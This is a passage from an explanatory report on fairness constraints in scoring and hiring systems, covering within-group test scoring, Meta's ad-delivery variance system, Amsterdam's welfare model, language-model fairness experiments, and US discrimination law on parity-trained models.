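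A National Academy of Sciences committee reviewed the system in 1989. *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter of the committee's report, gives an example from Job Family IV in which a black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with a raw score of 327 both received a reported score of 70. An employer who accepted everyone with a reported score of at least 70 was therefore using a raw-score cut-off of 283 for black applicants and 327 for white applicants.

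Equal raw scores therefore became different reported scores. In the samples of workers used for the conversion, black workers' average score for this job family was one standard deviation below that of the "other" group. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the conversion is roughly as follows.

| Raw score | Reported score, black applicant | Reported score, white applicant |
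|---|---|---|
| 283 | 70 | about 32 |
| 327 | about 94 | 70 |

Within-group scoring was thus a form of group-specific threshold, and it kept the order of raw scores within each group.

Employers saw the percentile but not the applicant's group or the size of the adjustment. The committee warned that employers might assume that people with the same reported score had the same raw score, or would perform equally well. Applicants could be misled too. Reason describes a man who took the test in Virginia in 1989 and was given a handout that wrongly said a score of 50 meant doing better than 49% of test-takers nationwide. An auditor who matched applicants on their reported scores would have found no difference in treatment, because the scores already contained the adjustment.

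The committee calculated the effects of different referral rules, assuming that offices referred 20% of majority applicants and that the test predicted performance equally well for both groups.

| Referral rule | Correlation with job performance | Minority applicants referred |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.22 | 4% |
| Within-group percentile | 0.20 | 20% |
| Performance-based adjustment | 0.20 | 19% |

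The loss of predictive power is small because the test was already a weak predictor. In a second calculation, the committee assumed that the test slightly overestimated black workers' performance, and within-group scoring lowered the correlation from 0.23 to 0.18. The committee considered such losses trivial for an employer who takes one applicant in three, but larger for one with 10 or 20 good candidates for every opening.

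It also considered referring people at random from everyone above a minimum score. This was the only alternative to raw scores that did not use race, but it cut the correlation to 0.13 or 0.09, depending on the minimum, and did not raise minority referrals much. The lottery in the lending example has the same weakness, since it ignores most of the information in the scores.

### Alike in test score or alike at work

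The committee's main argument for adjusting scores would hold even if the labels were unbiased. The committee estimated that the average correlation between test scores and supervisors' ratings was only 0.3, so many people with low scores would have done the job well. If one group has lower scores on average, more of its capable members fall below any common cut-off. A study of 136 employed carpenters illustrates the problem.

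| Job performance and test result | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Good, passed | 60 | 8 |
| Good, failed | 11 | 8 |
| Poor, passed | 9 | 5 |
| Poor, failed | 11 | 24 |

Of the carpenters who failed the test, 50% of the white ones and 25% of the black ones were good workers. Black carpenters therefore performed worse than white carpenters with the same test result, so this comparison gives no reason to raise their scores. But among good workers, the test would have rejected 50% of the black carpenters and only 15% of the white ones.

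Both comparisons use the same records and treat similar people alike, but the first defines "similar" as having the same test result and the second as doing the job equally well. An employer can observe only the test result when hiring, which is a practical argument for the first comparison. The committee gave weight to the second, and thought that the errors of a weak test should not fall mostly on groups already burdened by discrimination.

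It also worked out how large an adjustment this argument supports. If m is the gap between the groups' average scores and r is the correlation between the test and job performance, the amount to add to each minority score is, in the simplest case,

(1 − r²) × m

With r = 0.3, this is 91% of the gap, almost the same as full within-group scoring. With r = 0.8 it would be 36%, and with a perfect test it would be zero. So the argument supports referral rates close to demographic parity only when the test is a poor predictor.

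The committee recommended keeping some form of score adjustment, but had reservations about its legality and how people would interpret the scores. Congress banned group-adjusted test scores in 1991. The committee's performance figures come from supervisors' ratings of people who already had jobs, and those ratings may have been biased. The figures cannot show how well rejected applicants would have done, or how many people got or lost a job because of the adjustment.

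Illinois took an approach closer to group-blind training, using race to choose the questions on a test for prospective insurance agents but not to score the answers. The Golden Rule Insurance Company had sued over the test on behalf of five black candidates who failed it in 1976. The settlement required test designers to prefer questions on which black and white candidates' success rates differed by no more than 15 percentage points, provided that at least 40% of all candidates answered correctly.

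According to a committee member who also advised on the Illinois test, this only modestly narrowed the gap in scores. Designers had few interchangeable questions to choose from. The two conditions also conflicted, because gaps are smallest on very easy and very hard questions, and the 40% rule excluded the hard ones. Like the covariance constraint on the admissions data, the procedure used group information in the design and fell well short of equal results.

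### How Meta steers housing adverts

In June 2022, the US Justice Department sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, alleging that the algorithms that chose which users received housing adverts relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act. Meta settled, paid the maximum civil penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) reports that the system started with US housing adverts in January 2023 and covered US employment and credit adverts by October.

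Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta’s Ad Delivery*, describe how it works. The "eligible audience" consists of recent users who fit the advertiser's targeting. The system calculates each group's share of all the advert views that this audience had in the past 30 days, from any advertiser. It compares this eligible ratio with the delivery ratio, the group's share of views of the advert in question:

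variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|, summed over groups

If men and women each had half of the eligible views but women had 60% of the advert's views, the variance would be 10%. At zero variance, the advert makes up the same share of each group's eligible views, which is demographic parity measured over views instead of people.

Meta uses the sex that people report for themselves. It estimates the probabilities of a person's race from their surname and postcode, and adds random noise to the race totals to protect privacy. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) notes that Meta does not keep an estimate of race in its user database.

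Adverts compete in an automatic auction each time somebody could see one. An advert's value in the auction is

bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score

The Variance Reduction System uses a machine-learning module to raise or lower the bid based on the latest variance and an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the user. The module does not receive the user's race or sex. But because it learns which changes reduce variance, it can rely on traces of group membership in the embedding, much as the image networks relied on inferred sex. The system could therefore bid differently for two users who are equally likely to respond to an advert. Nobody outside Meta can tell how often this happens without data on individual auctions.

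### Compliance figures and an outside test

The settlement set the share of housing adverts that had to stay below 5% or 10% variance. Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and pays, checked the results with the Justice Department's consent. The table gives its figures for adverts with more than 1,000 views between May and August 2024.

| Measure | Required share of adverts | Achieved share |
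|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met all four targets for adverts with at least 300 views. But Guidehouse calculated these results from totals that Meta supplied. It had no records of individual users from the reporting period and tested Meta's methods on artificial data instead. In those data, the results were sensitive to the minimum probability required to assign someone to a racial group. Guidehouse considered Meta's threshold of 50% reasonable.

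Imana and colleagues ran the first independent experiments. They bought 36 pairs of adverts for products such as hair care, golf and insurance, spending $20 on each advert. They labelled one advert in each pair as housing, which switched the system on. For race, variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it in all 18 pairs. For sex, variance was already below 5% without the system in 15 of 18 pairs.

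The researchers had no access to Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the adverts' average results with the system switched on. Those adverts therefore look close to the target almost by construction. A hair-care advert gives more direct evidence. Black users accounted for 60% to 65% of its views without the system and 43% to 44% with it, so the system clearly changed who saw the advert.

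Across all the pairs, the system lowered the number of people reached by an average of 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. In four of six comparisons for the hair-care advert, reach fell for both groups, including the group that had been missing out. In one of these, the advert reached 202 fewer women and 126 fewer men. The six comparisons cover only one advert. The adverts in each pair also went to different audiences, so competition from other advertisers may explain some of the difference.

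Imana and colleagues also split the same budget equally among black men, black women, white men and white women, and ran a separate campaign for each. In the vast majority of the 36 comparisons, this reached more people in each group than Meta's system did. Evening out the audience therefore did not require the loss of reach. However, splitting the budget this way explicitly uses group membership, and Meta bars housing advertisers from targeting by characteristics such as sex.

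The measure counts views rather than people, so an advert that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times has zero variance if the eligible views are split equally between men and women. The targets also give every advert equal weight, whatever its size. In a sample of 32,867 political adverts, the largest 19% had 78.9% of all views, so a company could in principle meet an 81% target while leaving most views unadjusted. Imana and colleagues do not report that Meta did this.

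When the researchers labelled the hair-care advert as credit or employment, black users had 55% to 60% of the views, close to the share without the system. The system therefore seems to have had less effect on these types of advert, to which Meta extended it voluntarily, though this evidence also comes from one advert.

Advertisers receive no information about how the system changes their bids or costs, and Guidehouse does not receive cost data either. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) describes the system as still operating in July 2025. Court oversight was due to run until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system since then.

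### Amsterdam's welfare checks

Amsterdam's Smart Check model selected welfare applications for investigation. Being selected was a burden because investigators could request bank statements or visit applicants' homes. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which reprints a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The model's 15 inputs included an applicant's assets and number of past addresses, but not sex, nationality or age.

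The city did not aim for demographic parity. It wanted each group to have the same false positive share, which Lighthouse Reports defines as

people wrongly flagged / all people in the group

This choice mattered because the first model looked biased in different directions on different measures.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, of everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
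| Wrongly flagged, of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch applicants. But a larger share of its flags were wrong for Dutch applicants. A critic of equalising outcomes could use the last row to argue that the model already flagged Dutch applicants on weaker evidence. The city gave more weight to the harm of being investigated without cause.

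To correct the model, the city used a form of reweighing on the training records. Among cases that had merited investigation, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western applicants. It did the reverse among cases that had not. Since the model did not receive nationality, it could lower the risk scores of non-Western applicants only by changing how it scored the 15 inputs. Western applicants with similar answers would have received the same change.

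In tests, the correction made the false positive share nearly equal for Western and non-Western applicants. The city then used the model on all new applications from June to August 2023. The table shows which groups were more likely to be wrongly flagged.

| Stage | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Human caseworkers | Dutch applicants | women |
| First model, tested on past applications | non-Dutch applicants, by about 30% | men, by 14% |
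| Reweighted model, tested on past applications | about equal | men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch applicants | women, by 22% |

The difference between men and women also reversed, although the city had not tried to correct it. In the tests, reweighting had already increased the gap between full-time parents and other applicants in how often the model flagged applications that had nothing wrong with them.

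Lighthouse Reports found the pilot's poor performance difficult to explain. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants. The model was therefore likely to flag too many people, and a higher cut-off could have reduced the number. But a cut-off that is too low does not obviously explain why the direction of the bias changed.

The pilot's pattern resembles the caseworkers', so investigators' judgments may have contributed to it. The city had acknowledged that its labels involved subjective interpretation. During the pilot, the model entirely replaced the caseworkers' initial screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. The near-equality in tests on past applications did not hold for new ones, but the results do not establish that reweighting caused the reversal.

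The pilot mostly increased the number of investigations and hardly improved the share that found a problem. The city shelved the model in November 2023, and the Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists it as out of use.

Amsterdam was unusually open and gave the journalists several versions of the model, which they could use to score invented applicants. Anyone with the versions from before and after reweighting could check how the change affected an invented applicant's score. But data protection law prevented the city from releasing real applicants' records, so the journalists received only group totals. Those totals cannot show how many people got a different result because of reweighting, or whether similar applicants got different results.

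### Asking language models for equal rates

A large language model can make predictions from tables if someone first turns each row into text. In *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2024) tried to make such predictions satisfy demographic parity between men and women. They used standard datasets on income, credit and health coverage, so no real applicant was affected. The text included each person's sex, so the models could treat men and women differently without needing a proxy.

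The researchers tested four methods:

- **Optimised instructions.** A language model wrote an instruction about fairness, received the resulting selection rates and revised the instruction, up to 100 times.
- **Soft prompts.** The researchers tuned 50 units of the prompt as numbers instead of words, with a penalty on the gap between men and women.
- **Matched examples.** Before each prediction, the model saw similar people of the same sex with suggested answers. The researchers varied how many of those answers were positive for women and for men.
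- **Self-correction.** The model made predictions for 40 people at a time. If the selection rates differed by more than 15 percentage points, it changed the answers of people near the borderline.

Two of these methods closely resemble older ones. Self-correction reverses borderline decisions according to group, as massaging does with training labels and reject option classification does with finished decisions. With matched examples, the model gets different evidence about the right answer for a man and a woman whose records are otherwise identical. The table shows some results on US census income data, with parity measured by the ratio of selection rates.

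| Model and method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, optimised instruction | 77% | 77% | 78% | 94% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, optimised instruction | 79% | 78% | 51% | 95% |
| Mistral 7B, optimised instruction | 83% | 81% | 36% | 55% |
| Mistral 7B, matched examples | 83% | 80% | 36% | 93% |
| Mistral 7B, soft prompt | 83% | 75% | 36% | 90% |
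| Claude Sonnet, self-correction | 79% | 73% | 50% | 98% |

These figures probably overstate the performance of methods that involved choosing among many prompts or settings, because the researchers made that choice using parity measured on the test data. Self-correction with Claude Sonnet was also less accurate than predicting a lower income for everybody, which would be correct for about 76% of people in the census data. On health coverage, self-correction slightly widened the gap for both models tested.

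The researchers tried simple instructions that told models to ignore sex, to select men and women at the same rate, or to select women slightly more often. Each could help some models, but they found no instruction that worked consistently for all of them. Even when an optimised instruction worked, it was not always clear why.

Cherepanova and colleagues acknowledge that self-correction does not guarantee similar predictions for similar people. They measured accuracy and group rates but did not count how many men and women with matching records received different answers. An experimenter could count these cases by changing only the stated sex and repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of examples.

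### Preferences in résumé audits

In résumé audits of language models, researchers give a model the same résumé under names that suggest different races or sexes, then compare how often it recommends an interview. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added realistic details such as a company's description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the best candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, and the differences favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men.

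Because the résumés were otherwise the same, this is good evidence that the models treated candidates differently by perceived race and sex. Karvonen and Marks also edited the internal signals for race and sex in open models, which reduced the differences to below 2.5%. This suggests the models' recommendations depended on those signals.

The audit shows that finished models have the preference, but not what caused it. The cause could be fairness training, the text the models learned from, human feedback on their answers or the way they interpret a company's statements about diversity. Swapping names cannot separate these causes, however many résumés an audit includes. To isolate the effect of fairness training, researchers would need to compare versions of the same model that differ only in whether the developer trained them for fairness.

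## How the law treats models trained for equal outcomes

If a US employer's hiring model selects far fewer people from one group, members of that group may sue for disparate impact. If the employer trains the model for demographic parity to avoid such a suit, applicants who lose out as a result may sue for disparate treatment.

### Title VII and separate cut-offs

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating against a person "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A worker can win by showing that the employer would have decided differently if the worker had belonged to another group. Since 1991, a worker has also been able to win by showing that group membership was one motivating factor among several. In Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services (2025), the Supreme Court held that the same standards protect members of majority and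 minority groups. A man who loses a job because of a parity constraint can therefore sue under the same standards as a woman who loses a job to a manager's prejudice.

Congress added a more specific ban in 1991, which ended within-group scoring on the federal aptitude test. Employers may not adjust the scores of employment tests, "use different cutoff scores" or otherwise alter the results because of a protected attribute. Lohaus and colleagues point out that the ban applies even when the purpose is affirmative action. An employer that set a test cut-off of 0.55 for men and 0.45 for women would clearly violate it. A group-blind model is harder to classify, because it gives each applicant only one score and there is no earlier result to alter. The ban covers only employment, so it does not settle what lenders or universities may do.

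In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven, Connecticut, had discriminated because of race by discarding the results of its firefighters' promotion exams. On the exam for lieutenants, 25 of 43 white candidates passed but only 6 of 19 black candidates, so the black pass rate was 54% of the white one. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit, and firefighters who had done well sued. The Court held that, to justify its decision, the city needed a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. The gap in pass rates was not enough, because the city could have defended the exams as job-related.

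The Court treated designing a test differently from discarding its results. Before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. New Haven's consultants had deliberately included extra minority firefighters in the research behind the exam, to avoid unintentionally favouring white candidates. The Court did not object to this.

### The argument from equal behaviour

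Lohaus and colleagues argue in three steps that some group-blind, parity-trained models commit disparate treatment.

They start by arguing that an inferred attribute counts as much as a recorded one. An employer that wants to treat men and women differently can do so whether it reads their sex from a form or infers it from a photograph. They also cite Hunt v. Cromartie (1999), a dispute over an electoral map in North Carolina, but overstate the decision when they say the plaintiffs showed that location had served as a proxy for race. The Supreme Court sent the case back for trial because the mapmakers' motive was in dispute, and in 2001 it ruled for the state. But the Court did accept that a map can discriminate by race without mentioning it if its drafters had a racial purpose, which is enough to support the argument.

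Lohaus and colleagues apply a test for disparate treatment to their own merged network, which openly shifts scores by inferred sex. The test comes from Troupe v. May Department Stores (1994), an appeals court case about a pregnant employee. A worker can support a claim with evidence, even if it is not rigorously statistical, that "similarly situated" colleagues outside the protected group "received systematically better treatment". Lohaus and colleagues count people as similarly situated if an unconstrained network gives them similar scores. By that definition, the merged network treats similarly situated men and women differently by design.

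The last step extends this conclusion to networks trained with a parity penalty or on massaged labels. In the experiments, some of these networks made nearly the same decisions as the merged network. Lohaus and colleagues reason that if the test depends on how a system treats people, systems that treat people the same way should get the same legal result.

This step is weaker than the other two, because disparate treatment also depends on why an employer acted. If two employers used the same rule, one to equalise selection rates and the other because it best predicted performance, only the first would have acted because of sex. The purpose of a parity-trained model is usually clear, because its training code penalises the gap between groups. A plaintiff would still need to test the particular model, since the networks resembled the merged one more closely on some tasks than on others.

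An individual plaintiff could not be sure that they lost out because of their sex, since retrained networks also disagree about many people. But statistics about groups can support a claim that an employer has a "pattern or practice" of intentional discrimination, according to *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for federal agencies.

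An employer could reply that biased labels make the unconstrained score a poor guide to who is similarly situated. Lohaus and colleagues consider this defence valid only in very narrow circumstances. They note that the legal scholar Michael Selmi made a similar point about Ricci, arguing that New Haven would have had a stronger defence if it had challenged how well the exam predicted performance.

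### Designing a process or altering its results

Other scholars see more room for designers to use protected attributes. Following the distinction in *Ricci*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues argued in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that using race or sex while designing an algorithm is legally safer than changing individuals' scores afterwards. Lohaus and colleagues reply that this argument depends on not knowing how the trained system behaves. Once an audit shows that a model shifts scores by inferred sex, an employer can't easily describe the training as a neutral design choice.

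Deborah Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) went further than Kroll and colleagues, arguing that because disparate treatment depends on intent, a system may sometimes use a protected attribute even when it makes decisions. A plausible example is a medical model that uses a patient's sex to interpret a symptom that means different things in men and women.

In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2019), Jason Bent took a stricter view of what counts as different treatment, arguing that a developer who combines racial data with any fairness constraint, even only in training, shows an intent to treat races differently. He also proposed comparing a model's decisions with and without the constraint and treating each changed decision as evidence. Lohaus and colleagues object that a new random seed also changes many decisions, so only a systematic difference across many people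 is informative.

Bent still concluded that the law leaves room for race-aware design as a form of affirmative action. In United Steelworkers v. Weber (1979) and Johnson v. Transportation Agency (1987), the Supreme Court allowed employers to adopt limited voluntary plans that favoured under-represented groups. The Office of Legal Counsel suggests that later decisions, including the 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions, have undercut both rulings.

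In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Pauline Kim objected that starting from affirmative action concedes too much. Building a model involves many choices, and developers can take race into account in some of them without disadvantaging anyone because of race. Kim argues that a court should first ask whether a particular choice discriminates at all, and apply the stricter rules for affirmative action only if it does.

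Lohaus and colleagues also think the answer depends on the type of constraint. A constraint on error rates may be lawful, in their view, because it can ensure that a model works about as well for one group as for another. Demographic parity is harder to defend because it sets a target for the results. They write that making a whole process more inclusive is generally preferable under US law to imposing quotas on its outcomes, but that fairness is extremely hard to define for an opaque model except through outcomes. They conclude that the parity methods they tested are unlikely to be suitable in education, employment or housing unless legislators change the law. The problem is most serious when the original gap between groups is large and the constraint is strict.

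Kim's approach better fits the range of what developers do. Collecting more records from an under-represented group resembles the research behind New Haven's exam. A penalty that pushes one group's scores down until selection rates match is much more like setting separate cut-offs. For that kind of training, Bent's argument and the experiments by Lohaus and colleagues support each other, since the constraint is evidence of purpose and the model's decisions show its effect.

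The Office of Legal Counsel holds that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination against the group it disadvantages if its purpose is to alter racial balance. This position would weaken the distinction between process and results. A group-blind model trained for racial parity would fit the office's description of intentional discrimination. The office relies partly on Justice Samuel Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a case, so the position is not settled law.

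Lohaus and colleagues cite no court ruling on a group-blind model trained for parity. The closest lawsuit, the AI company xAI's challenge to a Colorado law, had not led to such a ruling by mid-November 2026. Both sides therefore argue by analogy from cases about human decisions.

### What an employer has to justify

Disparate-impact law requires employers to justify unequal selection rates, not to eliminate them. A case under Title VII has three stages:

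1. The worker identifies a particular practice and shows that it causes the disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity.

The law firm Parsons Behle & Latimer (2026) gives the example of a rule that employees must be able to lift 100 pounds, which may exclude far more women than men and is lawful only if the employer can justify it. Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971) established this disparate-impact doctrine. The employer in that case required a high-school education or a pass on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded black workers, and neither was significantly related to performance in the jobs. Title VII states that it does not require preferential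 treatment to correct an imbalance in a workforce.

Suppose a hiring test selected 70% of one group and 50% of another, as the cut-off in the lending example did. The ratio of these rates is about 71%, below the 80% rule of thumb, but the employer could keep the test by showing that it predicts performance well enough. A worker might then propose a parity-trained model as an alternative. If that model were less accurate than the test, as the parity rules in the lending example are less accurate than the cut-off, the employer could argue that the model was not equally effective.

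A more promising alternative would be a model with the same accuracy and a smaller gap. Such models often exist, because even changing the random seed can shift the measured gap substantially. The employer could train many models for accuracy alone and, from the equally accurate ones, keep the one with the most similar selection rates across groups. The employer would then use group data to choose among the models but not to train them.

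Changing what a model predicts may also reduce disparate impact without adjusting decisions by group. In the US health-care algorithm, for instance, predicting a direct measure of health instead of costs could reduce the disadvantage to black patients without using anyone's race.

Defenders of disparate impact doctrine also value it because workers don't have to prove that an employer intended to discriminate, which matters when a model has learned a biased pattern without its developer noticing. When the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission decided to stop investigating disparate impact, Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain "inherent biases", according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

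### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The commission's decision followed the executive order of April 2025 against disparate-impact liability. In December 2025, the Justice Department rescinded parts of its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal funds. In February 2026, the commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether the commission's employment guidelines were constitutional. The office answered in June that they were not.

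The office's main argument is that the fear of lawsuits leads employers to adjust their decisions by race, as New Haven did. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so nearly every employer has reason to fear being sued. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and the office argues that it also forbids the government to pressure private employers into doing so.

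Rather than reject disparate-impact liability entirely, the office reads Title VII as using unequal results to expose practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. Its model is Louisiana v. Callais (2026), in which the Supreme Court interpreted part of the Voting Rights Act in a similar way. The office changes each stage of a Title VII case:

- Workers must show at every point in the litigation that the practice itself caused the disparity.
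- Employers need to show only that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. Tests such as aptitude tests and SAT scores are presumptively job-related.
- An alternative must match the original practice in effectiveness, cost and other burdens.

Under that presumption, even a test that predicts performance weakly, like the federal aptitude test, would be easier to defend. So would an ordinary model, which would give an employer less reason to train one for parity. The commission's 1978 guidelines, by contrast, call for an employer to validate a test that has unequal results, and they list 19 to 34 essential items of documentation, depending on the type of validation study.

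Disparate-impact liability may lead an employer to adopt parity training only to avoid a lawsuit, and that training can make decisions depend on inferred group membership. But the law already discourages employers from reacting to a gap in results this way. New Haven lost Ricci v. DeStefano (2009) because the racial gap in its promotion exam results did not justify discarding them. The Supreme Court also acknowledged the danger in Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities (2015). It kept disparate-impact liability under the Fair Housing Act, with safeguards, and warned that liability based solely on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions.

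The office's reading also fits poorly with the history of Title VII. In Griggs, the Supreme Court ruled against the employer even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The office replies that those findings were controversial and that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination. In 1991, Congress overrode a Supreme Court decision and made employers responsible for proving business necessity. Presuming that ordinary tests are job-related comes close to shifting that burden back to workers.

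The office also accepts that an employer may be liable for refusing an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. Yet an employer that adopts the alternative for that reason has acted to alter the balance between groups, which the office elsewhere in the opinion calls intentional discrimination. The office doesn't explain how an employer could avoid both problems. A developer who chose the model with the smallest gap between groups from a set of equally accurate ones would face the same uncertainty.

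Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) says that the opinion does not have the force of law and that employers can still be liable for disparate impact. An attorney quoted by SHRM, an association for human-resources professionals, said that private plaintiffs can still sue and that the 1978 guidelines remain in federal regulations. The commission has also proposed to stop requiring employers to report their workers' race and sex. A lawyer interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* called this ironic, because both sides in a discrimination case can use such data.

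### xAI's challenge to Colorado

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI, Senate Bill 24-205, in 2024. It would have required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026). The term covered both discriminatory treatment and discriminatory impact. The law exempted systems used solely to expand a pool of applicants or customers in order to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

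xAI sued in April 2026, before the law took effect. It argued among other things that the law violated free speech, was too vague and denied people the equal protection of the laws. The Justice Department joined the case 15 days later and made two equal-protection arguments. One was that the exemption authorised intentional discrimination. The other was that a duty to prevent unequal outcomes "effectively requires developers and deployers to expressly use demographic characteristics", in words quoted by Proskauer (2026). According to the complaint, users of AI systems would adjust them to remove disparities until "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*.

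This is the incentive argument applied to AI. The experiments on parity training support part of it by showing what demographic calibration can do to a model, but they do not show that Colorado's law would have made calibration necessary. The law prohibited only "unlawful" differential treatment or impact and required reasonable care, not equal selection rates. A developer might have met that standard by documenting why an input was relevant, correcting bad records or choosing a better label. The wording of the exemption gives the department a more direct argument, because it allowed the use of systems to pursue diversity in ways that the law might otherwise have treated as discrimination.

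According to Cooper and colleagues, President Trump claimed in a December 2025 executive order that the law forces models to "produce false results" to avoid unequal effects. Whether this criticism is fair depends on the training labels, because if they understate one group's performance, an uncorrected model also produces false results.

Colorado replaced the law before any court decided the issue. Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026, and its main duties start on 1 January 2027. These duties concern transparency rather than discriminatory outcomes, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Organisations must tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision, such as one about a job or loan. After an unfavourable decision, they must explain the system's role, and people can ask for wrong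 data to be corrected and for a human to reconsider the decision.

Existing discrimination law still applies, and the new act sets out how courts should divide fault between a system's developer and its user. It also voids contract clauses that compensate a company for the costs of its own discriminatory automated decisions, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) could help people investigate parity training. It requires organisations to keep, for at least three years, the records needed to show that they complied. These may include changelogs and documentation of "material mitigation changes", which might show when a company adjusted a model to reduce a disparity. The act also counts a decision as unfavourable if it gives a person materially worse terms than "similarly situated consumers" and those terms limit their access to something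 like credit. Its definitions do not explain who is similarly situated, so people could dispute whether it means having a similar recorded score or a similar true ability to repay. The act does not cover advertising, so it would not apply to a system like Meta's.

The lawsuit is on hold. On 27 April 2026, the court barred Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the old law or any replacement passed that legislative session. The order covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which xAI must make within 28 days after the state adopts its final rules. The rules were still in draft at a public hearing on 26 October (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). If the attorney general adopts them by the legal deadline of 1 January 2027, the request will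 be due by 29 January.

As of 16 November 2026, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed no ruling on the constitutional claims. A court may never rule on the equal-protection claim, because the replacement law lacks the duty that the Justice Department challenged. The old law is still a political target. The Trump administration singled it out in a July 2026 proposal on state AI laws, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

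### A school lottery before the Supreme Court

A case about schools may affect parity-trained models sooner. On 19 October 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County, which concerns admission to four selective middle schools in Maryland. The school system began to consider the poverty levels of pupils' current schools, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026). The share of places going to Asian American pupils then fell, because many of them attended schools in richer areas. A group of parents sued in 2020, alleging that the county had designed the policy to admit more black and Latino pupils.

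The county later replaced an extra in-person exam with a lottery. Pupils qualify for the lottery through their standardised test scores, and those at richer schools need a higher score than those at poorer ones. The rule does not mention race, but its cut-off depends on how rich the school is, which is associated with race. The cut-off of the best group-blind classifier under a parity constraint also depends on a feature associated with race.

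The county calls its policy "a colorblind lottery". The Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case without needing to decide why the county had chosen the policy. It found that Asian Americans made up a larger share of admissions than of applicants, and concluded that the parents had not shown harm. The parents argue that under this test a government could set racial targets, meet them and avoid any examination of its intent.

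Under demographic parity, each group's share of approvals equals its share of applicants, so a model that achieves parity exactly will always pass the Fourth Circuit's test. Suppose a public lender equalises approval rates in the lending example by cutting group A's approvals from 70 to 50. Group A makes up half of the applicants and now receives half of the approvals. Under the test, the change has not harmed group A, although 20 fewer of its members get loans.

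The Supreme Court will decide whether people who allege intentional discrimination through a neutral policy must show that the policy disproportionately harmed their group. If the parents win, their lawsuit could resume, and public bodies that use models trained for parity could no longer rely on equal selection rates as a complete defence. People who were not selected could then try to prove intent from the training objective.

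The parallel is limited because the case concerns the constitutional duties of public bodies, while most claims against private employers come under statutes such as Title VII. The county might also have reasons for its policy that do not depend on race, such as giving pupils at poorer schools a better chance, whereas a parity-trained model may use a proxy only because this narrows the gap between groups.

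### Positive action in European law

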